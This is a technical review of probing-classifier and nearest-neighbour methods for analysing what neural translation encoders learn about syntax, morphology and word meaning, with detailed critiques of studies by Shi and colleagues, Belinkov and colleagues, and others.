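# Extrinsic and intrinsic methods for finding out what neural translation encoders learn

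## What a translation encoder computes and two ways to study it

A neural machine translation system is a neural network that learns to translate from examples, often millions of source sentences, each paired with a translation. In the classic design, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder generates the translation from those vectors. Training adjusts both parts together to make the correct translations more probable. Nobody supplies a grammar or marks which words are nouns, but a good translation often depends on such facts, so the encoder's vectors may well contain information about them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed two kinds of method for finding out. Extrinsic methods train a separate classifier to predict linguistic labels from the vectors. Intrinsic methods examine the vectors' neighbours, distances and similarities directly,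 without training a classifier.

### From a sentence to its translation

To translate the English sentence "The man sleeps" into the French "L'homme dort", software first splits the English into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Early systems used whole words as tokens. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) kept the 160,000 most frequent source words and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. Later systems mostly use subwords, fragments that combine to spell rare words, so they need a smaller vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

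The network then looks up each token's row in a table that it learned in training. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of 1,000 numbers in the system of Sutskever and colleagues and 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. The embedding of "man" is the same in every sentence, including "Man the lifeboats", where the word is a verb. From the embeddings of the whole sentence, the encoder computes new vectors, called encoder states, which do depend on the surrounding words.

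The decoder produces the French one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in the target vocabulary, given the source sentence $x$ and the words $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ already produced, so that the probability of a whole translation is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here the output should be "L'", then "homme", then "dort", then an end-of-sentence symbol. The first step is harder than it looks because French has four forms of the definite article (le, la, les and l'), and the right one depends on the noun's number, gender and first sound. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) uses the same phrase, "the man", to show that a system cannot translate "the" without information about the word after it.

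### Recurrent encoders and transformers

The first successful encoders were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes the sentence in order and updates a hidden state at each word: $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the embedding of the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous word. Many systems used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a memory designed to hold information over long stretches of text. In the earliest versions, such as the one in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), the decoder received only a summary vector taken from the end of the input. The four-layer LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues encoded every sentence as 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. This made the system sensitive to source word order. Reversing the source sentences, which put their first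 words next to the first words of the translation, raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6.

BLEU is the usual score for translation quality in this literature. It measures how many words and short word sequences a system's output shares with human reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The score depends on the script that computes it. Sutskever and colleagues, for example, got 37.0 for a competing system whose official score was 35.8, so comparisons are safest within one study. BLEU also gives no credit for a correct word with a wrong ending, which lowers scores for languages with many endings. For this reason, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, preferred chrF++, which also counts overlapping characters. Newer neural metrics, such as COMET, agree better with human judges,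 but Hirak and colleagues considered them unreliable for languages with little data.

Bahdanau and colleagues removed the single-vector bottleneck. Their encoder runs one recurrent network forwards and another backwards, and joins the two hidden states at each word into one vector $h_j$, which thus reflects both what precedes the word and what follows it. Before producing output word $i$, the decoder computes a weighted sum of these vectors:

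$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

A small network, trained along with the rest of the system, computes the score $e_{ij}$, which reflects how relevant source word $j$ is to the next output word. This mechanism is called attention. When producing "l'", the decoder can draw on the vectors of both "the" and "man". On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75, and the system no longer broke down on long sentences. Attention also changes what researchers study in the encoder, because the decoder now draws on a vector for every source word instead of one for the whole sentence.

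The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced, keeps attention and drops recurrence. Its encoder is a stack of layers, six in the original. In each layer every position computes three vectors from its current content: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

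The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so the encoder needs a separate signal of position, which Vaswani and colleagues added to the embeddings. Information from "man" can reach "the" within a single layer, however far apart the two words are, whereas in a recurrent encoder it has to pass through every word in between.

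So "the state of word $i$" has to be defined by convention. Ghader and Monz (2019) compared the two designs in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*. They used the joined forward and backward outputs as the state for the LSTM (1,024 numbers) and the output of the top layer for the transformer (512 numbers). In both designs, a word has one embedding but a separate state for each occurrence. In their example, "deregulation" occurs in two sentences and has a different state in each, and the two states have different words as neighbors.

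Many current translators have no separate encoder. They are decoder-only large language models, in which one stack of layers processes the source text and the translation as a single sequence. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that a dedicated system trains on translation from the start, whereas a language model learns to translate from general multilingual text and may get extra translation training later. Encoder-decoder systems are still in use, above all NLLB-200, which Meta built for about 200 languages. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), NLLB was by far the strongest system tested. In *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), however, two open language models clearly beat NLLB on Sanskrit, and the better of them stayed ahead after both kinds of system had trained on Sanskrit data. The distinction between the designs is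 also becoming less clear, since one of the two approaches in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, builds a new encoder and decoder from a language model.

### The extrinsic recipe

An extrinsic method needs labels to predict. The most common are part-of-speech tags, which give a word's grammatical class. In "The man sleeps", "man" is a noun and "sleeps" is a verb. Labels can also describe morphological features, which are properties marked by a word's form, such as number, gender or tense. In Arabic, for example, the definite article is the prefix "Al-", and plural nouns usually end in "-wn" or "-yn" if masculine and "-At" if feminine. A full morphological tag combines all of a word's features, so there are many more full tags than part-of-speech tags. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) used 42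 part-of-speech tags and 1,969 full morphological tags for Arabic, and 54 and 214 for German.

Their procedure became the standard one, and it has three steps:

1. Train a translation system on pairs of sentences in the ordinary way. Belinkov and colleagues trained two-layer LSTM systems with attention on translated TED talks.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that its parameters can no longer change, and run it over sentences whose words have labels. For a sentence $s$, write $\mathrm{ENC}_i(s)$ for the state of word $i$, or $\mathrm{ENC}_i^l(s)$ for its state after layer $l$.
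3. Train a classifier, the probe, to predict the label of word $i$ from $\mathrm{ENC}_i(s)$ alone, and measure its accuracy on words outside its training data.

The probe in this case was a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer, usually of 500 units, the same size as the encoder's own state. In symbols, its prediction is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{ENC}_i(s) + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

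where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the output is a probability for each tag. Only the $W$s and $b$s change while the probe trains. That is the point of freezing: if the tagging task could adjust the encoder, high accuracy might reflect what the encoder had picked up from the tags rather than from translation. The labels came partly from human annotators and partly from automatic taggers. A tagger supplies far more data, but a probe trained on its output also learns its mistakes.

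Belinkov and colleagues kept the probe's design fixed and compared its accuracy as they varied the layer, the target language or the way the encoder represented words. They were not trying to build a good tagger, so the accuracy means little as a measure of tagging performance. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) treats training a probe as estimating the mutual information between states and labels, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. On this view, a weak result is ambiguous, because a poor probe can miss information that is there.

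### The intrinsic recipe

The intrinsic recipe also begins with a trained translator and a set of extracted states, but it replaces the probe with direct comparison. Ghader and Monz ran their systems over 100,000 sentences held out from training and saved the state of every token, together with the token itself and its position. They then measured how close two states $u$ and $v$ lie by their cosine similarity,

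$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each occurrence of a word they kept the ten nearest states and looked at which words these belonged to. To see what context had added, they made a second list of neighbours from the word embeddings and counted the overlap between the two.

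Intrinsic methods can compare more than neighbours. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) took the states of words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages from an NLLB-200 encoder, averaged them by concept and by language, and asked whether different concepts lie further apart than different languages' words for the same concept. Mathewson calls this "probing" the encoder, but the method is intrinsic because it uses distances and similarities rather than a classifier.

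Calculating a cosine doesn't require labels, but interpreting the result usually does. Ghader and Monz checked neighbours against WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between word meanings, and against the output of an automatic parser. An intrinsic method therefore still uses outside linguistic knowledge, but it has no training step that could fit the vectors to that knowledge.

### Where the two names come from

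Belinkov and colleagues called their part-of-speech and morphological tagging tasks "extrinsic" because the tasks lie outside translation. Two years later, Ghader and Monz contrasted their neighbour analysis with that approach and described their analysis as comparing architectures "in a more intrinsic way". It was only relatively intrinsic, because it also drew heavily on dictionaries and parsers.

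The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have different, older meanings in two related areas, neither of which uses them for methods of studying what an encoder's states contain. Research on word embeddings uses them for two ways of grading the embeddings. Intrinsic evaluation usually tests the vectors against human similarity judgements or on analogy puzzles, while extrinsic evaluation measures how much they help a practical application. In the evaluation of translation quality, an intrinsic measure such as BLEU scores the translated text itself, and an extrinsic measure tests whether the text serves a purpose, such as letting readers answer questions from it.

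### Decodable, organising, used

A study that reports that an encoder "captures" grammatical number could mean that number is decodable, so a probe can predict singular or plural from the encoder's states. It could also mean that number organises the states, so singulars lie near singulars and plurals near plurals. Or it could mean that the translator uses number, so changing this part of the state would change the French translation.

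A probe can decode a property perfectly even when that property has little effect on which states are neighbours. In a toy example, each state consists of 500 values, each either +1 or −1. The first is +1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones, and the other 499 are coin flips. A probe that reads the first value always identifies grammatical number correctly. But the cosine between two states averages 0.002 when they agree in number and −0.002 when they disagree, while the coin flips typically shift it by about 0.045 in either direction. Someone who looked at only a few neighbour lists could easily miss such a weak effect.

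Even if the encoder's states contain a property, the decoder may not use it. In this toy case, the decoder might ignore the first number and get the plural from somewhere else. It might also rely on information stored in a form too complex for a small probe to recover. Testing for use requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the states. For example, a researcher could alter what marks "man" as singular, run the decoder, and check whether "L'homme dort" becomes "Les hommes dorment". Neither method includes that step. A probe's accuracy is evidence that a property is decodable, and neighbours and distances are evidence about how the states are organised.

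## Predicting syntax from encoder states: Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016)

*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) was an early test of whether grammar can be decoded from a translation encoder. Before neural networks, statistical translation systems had moved from translating phrases to using parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into larger units. Neural systems receive only strings of words, so Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether, and how much, they learn source syntax as a by-product of learning to translate. Shi's doctoral dissertation, *Neural sequence models* (2018), presented the study again alongside related work on how neural translation systems produce output of the right length.

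### Five models with one architecture

Every model in the study had a two-layer LSTM encoder and decoder with 1,000 units per layer and no attention. Shi and colleagues left out attention so that the encoder's final state had to summarise the whole sentence.

Two of the models were ordinary translators, from English into French and from English into German. Each learned from about four million sentence pairs, and neither was strong: their BLEU scores were 24.6 and 12.6. Two more were autoencoders, which have the same architecture but learn to reproduce their input instead of translating it. One copied normal English sentences and the other copied sentences with their words in scrambled order, with BLEU scores of 89.1 and 88.8. The fifth model was a neural parser. It took in an English sentence and wrote out the parse tree as a string of brackets and labels, so that "The man sleeps" becomes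 something like

$$\text{(S (NP DT NN) (VP VBZ))}$$

This describes a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (a determiner and a noun) and a verb phrase (a present-tense verb). The neural parser learned from about 162,000 trees in published collections and eight million more that the Charniak-Johnson parser had produced automatically.

Shi and colleagues used the autoencoders, which only copy their input and have no obvious need for grammar, as a lower bound, and the neural parser, which needs a great deal of it, as an upper bound. They then looked at where the translators fell between the two, which is more informative than the accuracy itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, calculated that giving each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag, whatever the sentence, is right for 89.9% of words in *Wall Street Journal* text.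 A probe's score of 90% on this task is therefore almost no evidence about context, though the same score would be impressive on a choice between 20 sentence structures. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, discusses the general problem that an accuracy is hard to judge without both a baseline and an upper bound, or "skyline".

Neither bound is a strict limit. The neural parser, which gives the upper bound, mostly learned to imitate another parser that makes mistakes of its own. The lower bound, from the autoencoders, is even less reliable. Zhang and Bowman found that a probe could correctly predict 93.7% of part-of-speech tags from the first layer of an untrained LSTM encoder with random weights, compared with 90.8% to 93.1% from the same layer of their autoencoders. They explain that random weights preserve a lot of information about which words are nearby, so a probe with enough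 labelled data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. With only 1% of the labelled data, the probe's accuracy on the random encoder fell to 74.5%, below its accuracy on all the autoencoders. An autoencoder therefore shows what a network of this design holds after training on a task that doesn't require grammar, but not the least that a probe could find.

### A linear probe for five labels

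The first experiment started with voice. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 English sentences, used rules to label each one active or passive from its parse tree, and ran them through the English-French encoder. From the final state of each sentence they took a vector $c$ of 1,000 cell values, the contents of the LSTM's memory. A logistic regression then learned from 9,000 of these vectors to estimate

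$$P(\text{passive} \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot c + b)}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each unit. This is about as simple as a probe can be. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and guesses "passive" if the total is above zero.

The probe was right on 92.8% of the other 1,000 sentences. Always guessing "active" would have scored 82.8%, and the same kind of probe on the normal autoencoder's vectors scored 82.7%, one sentence worse. With a test set of this size, chance typically moves a score by about one percentage point, so the translator's ten-point lead is much larger than chance would normally produce.

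The full experiment covered all five models and five labels. Three labels describe the whole sentence. These are its voice, its tense (past or non-past) and its top-level sequence, which is the sequence of phrases directly below the top of the parse tree. The 19 most common sequences each had their own class, and all others shared a twentieth. The other two labels describe single words. These are the part-of-speech tag, with 45 classes, and the smallest phrase that contains the word, with 24. To predict these two, the probe used the encoder's state just after the word. In "The man sleeps", the voice is active, the tense is non-past, and the top-level sequence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. "Man" is a singular noun, and its smallest phrase is the noun phrase "the man".

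On voice and tense, the translators and the neural parser all reached about 95%, while both autoencoders stayed close to the majority baseline. On the other three labels, every model beat the baseline, but the autoencoders were well behind the translators. For the word labels, beating the baseline means little, because the baseline gives every word in the test the same tag. A state that identified only the current word would beat it easily, so the gap between translators and autoencoders is better evidence of what the encoders learn about syntax.

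The lower layer predicted the word labels better, while the upper layer predicted the sentence labels better, especially tense. Shi and colleagues suggested that the lower layer keeps local features and the upper layer holds more abstract information. Training may not explain the difference, at least for part-of-speech tags, because the lower layer of Zhang and Bowman's random encoder also predicted those tags better (93.7% against 90.5%).

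Shi and colleagues then tested how concentrated the information was. They trained the probe on all 1,000 units, discarded the units whose weights were closest to zero, and repeated this until only ten were left. For voice and tense, the probe was almost as accurate with ten units as with 1,000. It was much less accurate for the other labels, but this is hard to interpret because ten numbers then have to separate 20, 24 or 45 classes instead of two. Comparing models on the same label avoids this problem. For part-of-speech tags in the lower layer, the neural parser lost much less accuracy than the translators did, so a few of its units seem to specialise in tags, whereas the translators spread the information over many units. Shi also found that, in a similar English-French encoder, a weighted sum of ten units could account for about 96% of the variance in the number of words read so far.

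Shi and colleagues' results may reflect more than syntax. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, pointed out that the study may not have controlled for sentence length or for words that appear in both the training and test sentences. Length is probably a minor worry. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, a classifier given only sentence length scored 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentence length was also easier to predict from their autoencoders' states than from their translators' states, so length can't easily explain why translators outperform autoencoders.

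A more serious problem is that a probe might predict tense, and perhaps voice, by detecting a few telltale words. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form appeared in both training and test sentences, but a classifier that used only word counts still got tense right 77.7% of the time, because the other verbs in a sentence are usually in the same tense. Their results also suggest that individual words are easier to detect in a translator's states. When a probe used the final state of an LSTM to identify which of 1,000 mid-frequency words a sentence contained, it was right 55.6% of the time for an English-French translator and 23.3% for an autoencoder. Part of the translators' lead in the 2016 study may therefore come from easier word detection rather than from analysis of the sentence.

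### Writing out whole trees

Five labels cover only a small part of a sentence's grammar, so in their second experiment Shi and colleagues tried to extract the whole parse tree. They froze the encoder of a translator or autoencoder and attached a new decoder with random initial weights. They then trained this decoder on the neural parser's eight million sentences and trees to produce a tree from the frozen encoder's output. The procedure is still extrinsic, but the probe is now an entire LSTM decoder instead of a weighted sum.

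To score the trees, they compared the labelled brackets with those in hand-made trees for 2,416 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. A bracket is correct if it has the right label and covers the right words. Precision $P$ is the share of the decoder's brackets that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the reference brackets that the decoder found, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

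They also measured tree edit distance, the number of nodes one has to insert, delete or relabel to turn the decoder's tree into the correct one, so lower is better.

| What the encoder learned to do | BLEU on that task | F1 of the trees | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled English | 88.8 | 47 | 34 |
| Copy normal English | 89.1 | 59 | 31 |
| Translate into German | 12.6 | 80 | 17 |
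| Translate into French | 24.6 | 79 | 18 |
| Parse English | – | 90 | 12 |

The translators are much closer to the neural parser than to the autoencoders. It is also striking how little BLEU has to do with it. The German translator was poor at its job and had about half the French translator's BLEU score, yet its encoder supported equally good trees. (BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.)

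The F1 scores probably overstate the translators' performance, however. The decoder outputs tags instead of words, so a tree may not have as many leaves as the sentence has words, and the standard scoring program rejects trees where the numbers differ. It accepted 2,362 of the neural parser's trees but fewer than half of either translator's. The rejected sentences were probably harder, in which case the real gap between the translators and the neural parser is wider than ten points.

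These miscounts can occur even when an encoder tracks length well, because a tree needs exactly the right number of leaves. Using all 1,000 units of a layer in a similar encoder, Shi could account for at least 98% of the variance in the number of words read. If sentence lengths have a standard deviation of ten words, a prediction that accounts for 98% of the variance is still typically off by 1.4 words.

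Two checks partly make up for the missing trees. The first is edit distance, which doesn't require matching lengths and so covers nearly all the sentences. It also puts the translators well ahead of the autoencoders. The second compares the models on the 569 sentences for which all of them produced a tree that the program could score. The ranking is the same, but these sentences average only 12.5 words, roughly half the average for the whole test. The study's evidence is therefore strongest for short sentences and weaker for the long, nested ones where syntax is hardest.

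Shi and colleagues also sorted the errors on the shared set into types and compared each model's errors with the neural parser's. One type, "sense confusion", begins with a wrong tag for a single word. In their example, the decoder labelled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and the prepositional phrase it should have started was missing from the tree. Part-of-speech tags and tree structure are therefore not independent tests, since one wrong tag can remove a whole phrase. Shi and colleagues concluded that the translation encoders had learned a lot of syntax but still lacked various types of it.

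### How much the new decoder contributes

A two-layer LSTM decoder trained on eight million trees learns what English trees usually look like, so it can fill gaps in the encoder state with likely structures. It might even learn to parse. If the frozen state supplied only the words in order, a good enough decoder could work out the tree from them. An F1 of 80 therefore does not prove that the state contains all, or even 80%, of the tree.

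The autoencoders are the best answer to this objection. Their states hold enough information to reproduce most sentences almost word for word, but the decoder reached only 59 with the normal autoencoder. The decoder had the same size and training data each time, so the translators' 20-point lead must come from their encoders.

It is less clear whether the translators' states contain an analysis of the sentence or just encode the words in a form that a new decoder learns to use more easily. An encoder with random weights, which has no learned analysis, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one. The evidence supports the claim that trees are easier to get from a translator's states than from a copier's, but it does not establish that the translator itself builds anything like a tree.

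### The autoencoder puzzle

The linear probe predicted voice from the autoencoder's final encoder state no better than always guessing "active", which is surprising because the decoder reproduces the sentence from that state alone at BLEU 89. Voice could therefore be recovered by running the decoder, parsing its output and applying the rules that produced the original labels. This method would get a few sentences wrong, but voice usually depends on only two or three words, so it should do far better than the majority guess. Since processing a vector can't add information about the input, the information about voice must already be in the state.

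Shi et al. correctly say that voice is "no longer easily accessed" from the autoencoder's vector. A few pages later, they describe the same result by saying that the autoencoders "do not learn to record this information". This can't be literally true, because the autoencoders' copies are in the correct voice.

A linear probe can miss voice partly because voice depends on combinations of words. As a toy example, suppose an autoencoder stored each sentence as a row of slots, one per word. "She was seen" is passive and has "was" in slot 2 and "seen" in slot 3. "The man in black was seen" is also passive, with the same words in slots 5 and 6. But "She was glad he had seen it" is active and has "was" in slot 2 and "seen" in slot 6, while "They had seen it was late" is also active and has "seen" in slot 3 and "was" in slot 5. A linear probe gives each word in each slot a fixed score and adds the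 scores up. For "was" and "seen", the two passive sentences together have the same four scores as the two active ones, so these scores alone cannot put both passives above the probe's threshold and both actives below it. Other words may help, but the probe cannot detect the combination that defines the passive, even though every word is stored.

Real networks use codes that are harder to read than a row of slots. Shi trained an LSTM with only four units to copy strings of the letters a and b. One unit recorded the string's approximate length. Another recorded how many more b's than a's it contained, plus a small amount if it ended in a. A third recorded how many a's came at the start, and the fourth had a more diffuse role. No unit records whether a particular letter, such as the fifth, is an a, but the decoder can rebuild the string from all four values together. Conneau and colleagues'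 full-size autoencoder may store words in a similar way. Its whole task was to reproduce its input, yet their probe could rarely tell which of the 1,000 words a sentence contained. They suspected that the state holds the words in a complex form that the probe could not easily read.

Comparing accuracy with the majority baseline can also miss information. Since 82.8% of the test sentences are active, a well-calibrated probe guesses "passive" only if the encoder state favours passive by a factor of more than 82.8/17.2, or about 4.8. Evidence that doubled the odds of a passive would raise its probability from 17% to 29%, but the probe would still guess "active" and its accuracy would not change. So the autoencoder's 82.7% accuracy doesn't rule out that a linear probe finds some information about voice in its states.

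Conneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of past and present sentences in their tense task. They also used 100,000 training sentences instead of 9,000. Logistic regression predicted tense with 80.0% accuracy from an autoencoder's final state and 86.0% from the English-French translator's, where guessing gives 50%. But unlike in the 2016 experiment, all their encoders started from pretrained word embeddings, which already carry information about tense. Even an encoder with random weights scored 83.7%, slightly more than the autoencoder, which was trained to copy its input.

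Later studies found the same weakness in other autoencoders, including an Arabic one that Belinkov and colleagues trained. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) used LSTMs with attention to predict the first, second and third phrases above each English word in the parse tree. Encoders that translated into other languages consistently beat a baseline that knew only the current word, but an English autoencoder with a BLEU score of 99.9 did not. This is much less puzzling than the 2016 result because, with attention, the decoder can copy a word using that word's own state, so no state has to encode much about the rest of the sentence.

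Even without attention, information can be in one layer and not the other, because the decoder receives both. Zhang and Bowman could predict only 70% to 80% of part-of-speech tags from the upper layer of autoencoders without attention, but 91% to 92% from the lower layer. The word alone gives 89.9%. Shi and colleagues tested the layers separately and found voice hard to predict from either, so the difficulty more likely comes from how voice is encoded than from which layer holds it.

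More recent work supports the same interpretation for modern language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, two different inputs to a decoder-only transformer almost never lead to the same final state. They also built an algorithm that recovers the text one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the states "pin down the input", and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

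Any property of the text can in principle be recovered from the state of such a model, so a failed probe can't mean that the state has lost the property. But the proof also covers untrained networks with random weights, so the fact that a state preserves the sentence is no evidence that the model has learned grammar. Encoders differ instead in how easily a probe can read a property from their states.

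## Predicting word structure and meaning from encoder layers

English marks little grammar on its words, so a study of English source sentences, like Shi and colleagues', reveals only a little about how encoders handle word structure. Arabic, Czech and German mark much more of it with prefixes and endings. Belinkov and colleagues therefore trained translation models from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and from Arabic into Hebrew and German, and measured how well a probe could tag the source words from the encoder's states. They varied the form in which words entered the encoder and the layer from which they took the states. From the layer results, they concluded more broadly that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers focus more on their meaning. Later studies, several by the same group, supported only part of this conclusion.

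### Words or characters as input

The encoder in the word-based translators looks up one embedding per word, while the character-based ones use a small convolutional network to compute each word's vector from its spelling. This network slides a window of six characters along the word and applies 1,000 learned pattern detectors, so it can pick up a prefix or an ending. The two-layer LSTM above it is unchanged.

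Arabic and German had both hand-annotated ("gold") and automatic ("predicted") tags, while French and Czech had only predicted ones. The table gives the probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tags and the BLEU score of each translator.

| Translator | Tags | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, characters | BLEU, words | BLEU, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | gold | 80.31 | 93.66 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
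| Arabic–Hebrew | gold | 78.20 | 92.48 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| German–English | gold | 87.68 | 94.57 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| French–English | predicted | 94.61 | 95.55 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Czech–English | predicted | 75.71 | 79.10 | 23.2 | 25.4 |

Character-based representations gave better tagging and translation than word-based ones in every language pair. On full morphological tags, the Arabic-English probe's accuracy rose from 67.66% to 81.66%, not far below the 84.1% of a dedicated Arabic tagger.

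Much of the difference comes from unfamiliar words. In the Arabic-Hebrew system, using characters raised part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall but by 37.6 points on words that were not in the training data. A word-based encoder has the same embedding for every word outside its vocabulary, so its state for such a word can reflect only the surrounding words. A character-based encoder can still detect the Arabic article "Al-" or a plural ending. Consistent with this, the probe often mistook definite nouns for indefinite ones when it used word-based states, but hardly ever when it used character-based ones. Accuracy also rose a lot for plural nouns but little for conjunctions and particles.

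The source of the labels also affects the scores. The word-based Arabic-English encoder scored 89.62% on predicted tags and 80.31% on gold tags, and its gap to the character-based encoder was 6 points on predicted tags and 13 on gold. The automatic taggers had labelled the translation data itself, where few words are new to the encoder, whereas the gold tags came with separate texts. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, mention this as an advantage of automatic labels. It also means that an encoder's measured knowledge of morphology depends partly on how many unknown words the test contains.

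The 2019 article also compared words and characters with two kinds of subword. Byte-pair encoding builds subwords from frequent letter sequences and may split "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful word parts, splits it into "shoot" and "ing". Characters were still best for predicting morphological tags, followed by Morfessor, byte-pair encoding and whole words. The best and worst differed by up to 14 points.

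Encoders that capture morphology better do not always translate better. On Russian, the morphology probe scored 88.8% with characters and 80.0% with byte-pair encoding, yet the Russian-English translator had a lower BLEU score with characters (21.3 against 22.4). Belinkov and colleagues found that character-based states were worse for predicting grammatical relations between words, especially distant ones, which may explain why characters sometimes hurt translation. This weakness was partly due to having too few layers. Adding a third layer raised accuracy on Czech syntactic relations from 89.3% to 90.2%, close to the best subword system's 90.3%.

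### Why layer 2 seemed to hold meaning

In the two-layer translation systems of 2017, the probe was more accurate on states from layer 1 than from layer 2. For word-based systems translating into English, part-of-speech accuracy was 93.6% on layer 1 and 93.5% on layer 2 for German, 95.1% and 94.6% for French, and 77.0% and 75.7% for Czech. Accuracy was usually higher on both layers than on the embeddings, where it was 91.1% for German.

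Czech with characters is an exception in the published results, scoring 79.1% at layer 1 and 80.6% at layer 2. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the paper's main comparison of words and characters gives Czech characters 79.10% and otherwise matches the layer 2 results exactly.

Adding a second layer nevertheless improved translation. In the Arabic-Hebrew system, BLEU rose by 1.11 points with words and by 0.56 with characters. Belinkov and colleagues reasoned that the upper layer must contribute something other than word structure, and suggested that it was word meaning.

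The study inferred this by elimination, because none of its tasks measured meaning. The upper layer might have collected information about syntax, as Shi and colleagues' results for tense and sentence structure suggested, or arranged the states so that attention could use them more easily. The argument also combines BLEU scores, which compare a one-layer translator with a two-layer one, with tagging scores, which compare two layers of the same translator. The tagging scores therefore don't show that adding a layer made the encoder as a whole worse at morphology.

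### Semantic tags

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea directly with semantic tags, which separate uses of a word that share a part of speech. For example, "herself" is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" but adds emphasis in "Sarah herself bought a book", and a Spanish translator needs *se* for the first and *misma* for the second. The 66 tags also distinguish "this" from "that", people from places, and the "and" that joins clauses from the "and" that joins words.

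The researchers trained four-layer LSTM translators from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, using two million sentences from United Nations documents. They trained a separate probe on each layer. The accuracies below are averages over the five target languages, and layer 0 is the embeddings.

| Encoder | Tags | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
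| Left to right only | part of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Left to right only | semantic | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Both directions | part of speech | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Both directions | semantic | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The results show the predicted pattern, but the differences are very small. In the left-to-right encoders, semantic tagging improved by 0.4 points from layer 1 to layer 4, while part-of-speech tagging fell by 0.1. The semantic gain ranged from 0.9 points with Spanish as the target language to zero with Chinese. Most of these gains were statistically significant, as expected with 266,000 test words. For part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 was best with Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but layer 4 was best with Spanish and French, so both kinds of tagging benefited from depth in those two systems.

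Letting the encoder read in both directions raised semantic accuracy at layer 1 from 87.8% to 91.3%, more than eight times the gain from three extra layers. The shallower translators also did slightly better than the deep ones. In a two-layer, left-to-right translator, layer 1 scored 88.5% and layer 2 scored 88.7%, both higher than the top layer of the four-layer system. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that higher layers appear necessary even for relatively simple lexical semantics, but their results for shallow models count against this.

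As in Zhang and Bowman's study, giving each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag was a strong baseline. Its accuracy of 91.95% roughly matched that of the left-to-right encoders, so this test hardly showed whether they used context. The same baseline got only 82.00% of the semantic tags right, six points below the encoders. An English autoencoder did much worse than the translation encoders on semantic tags, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4.

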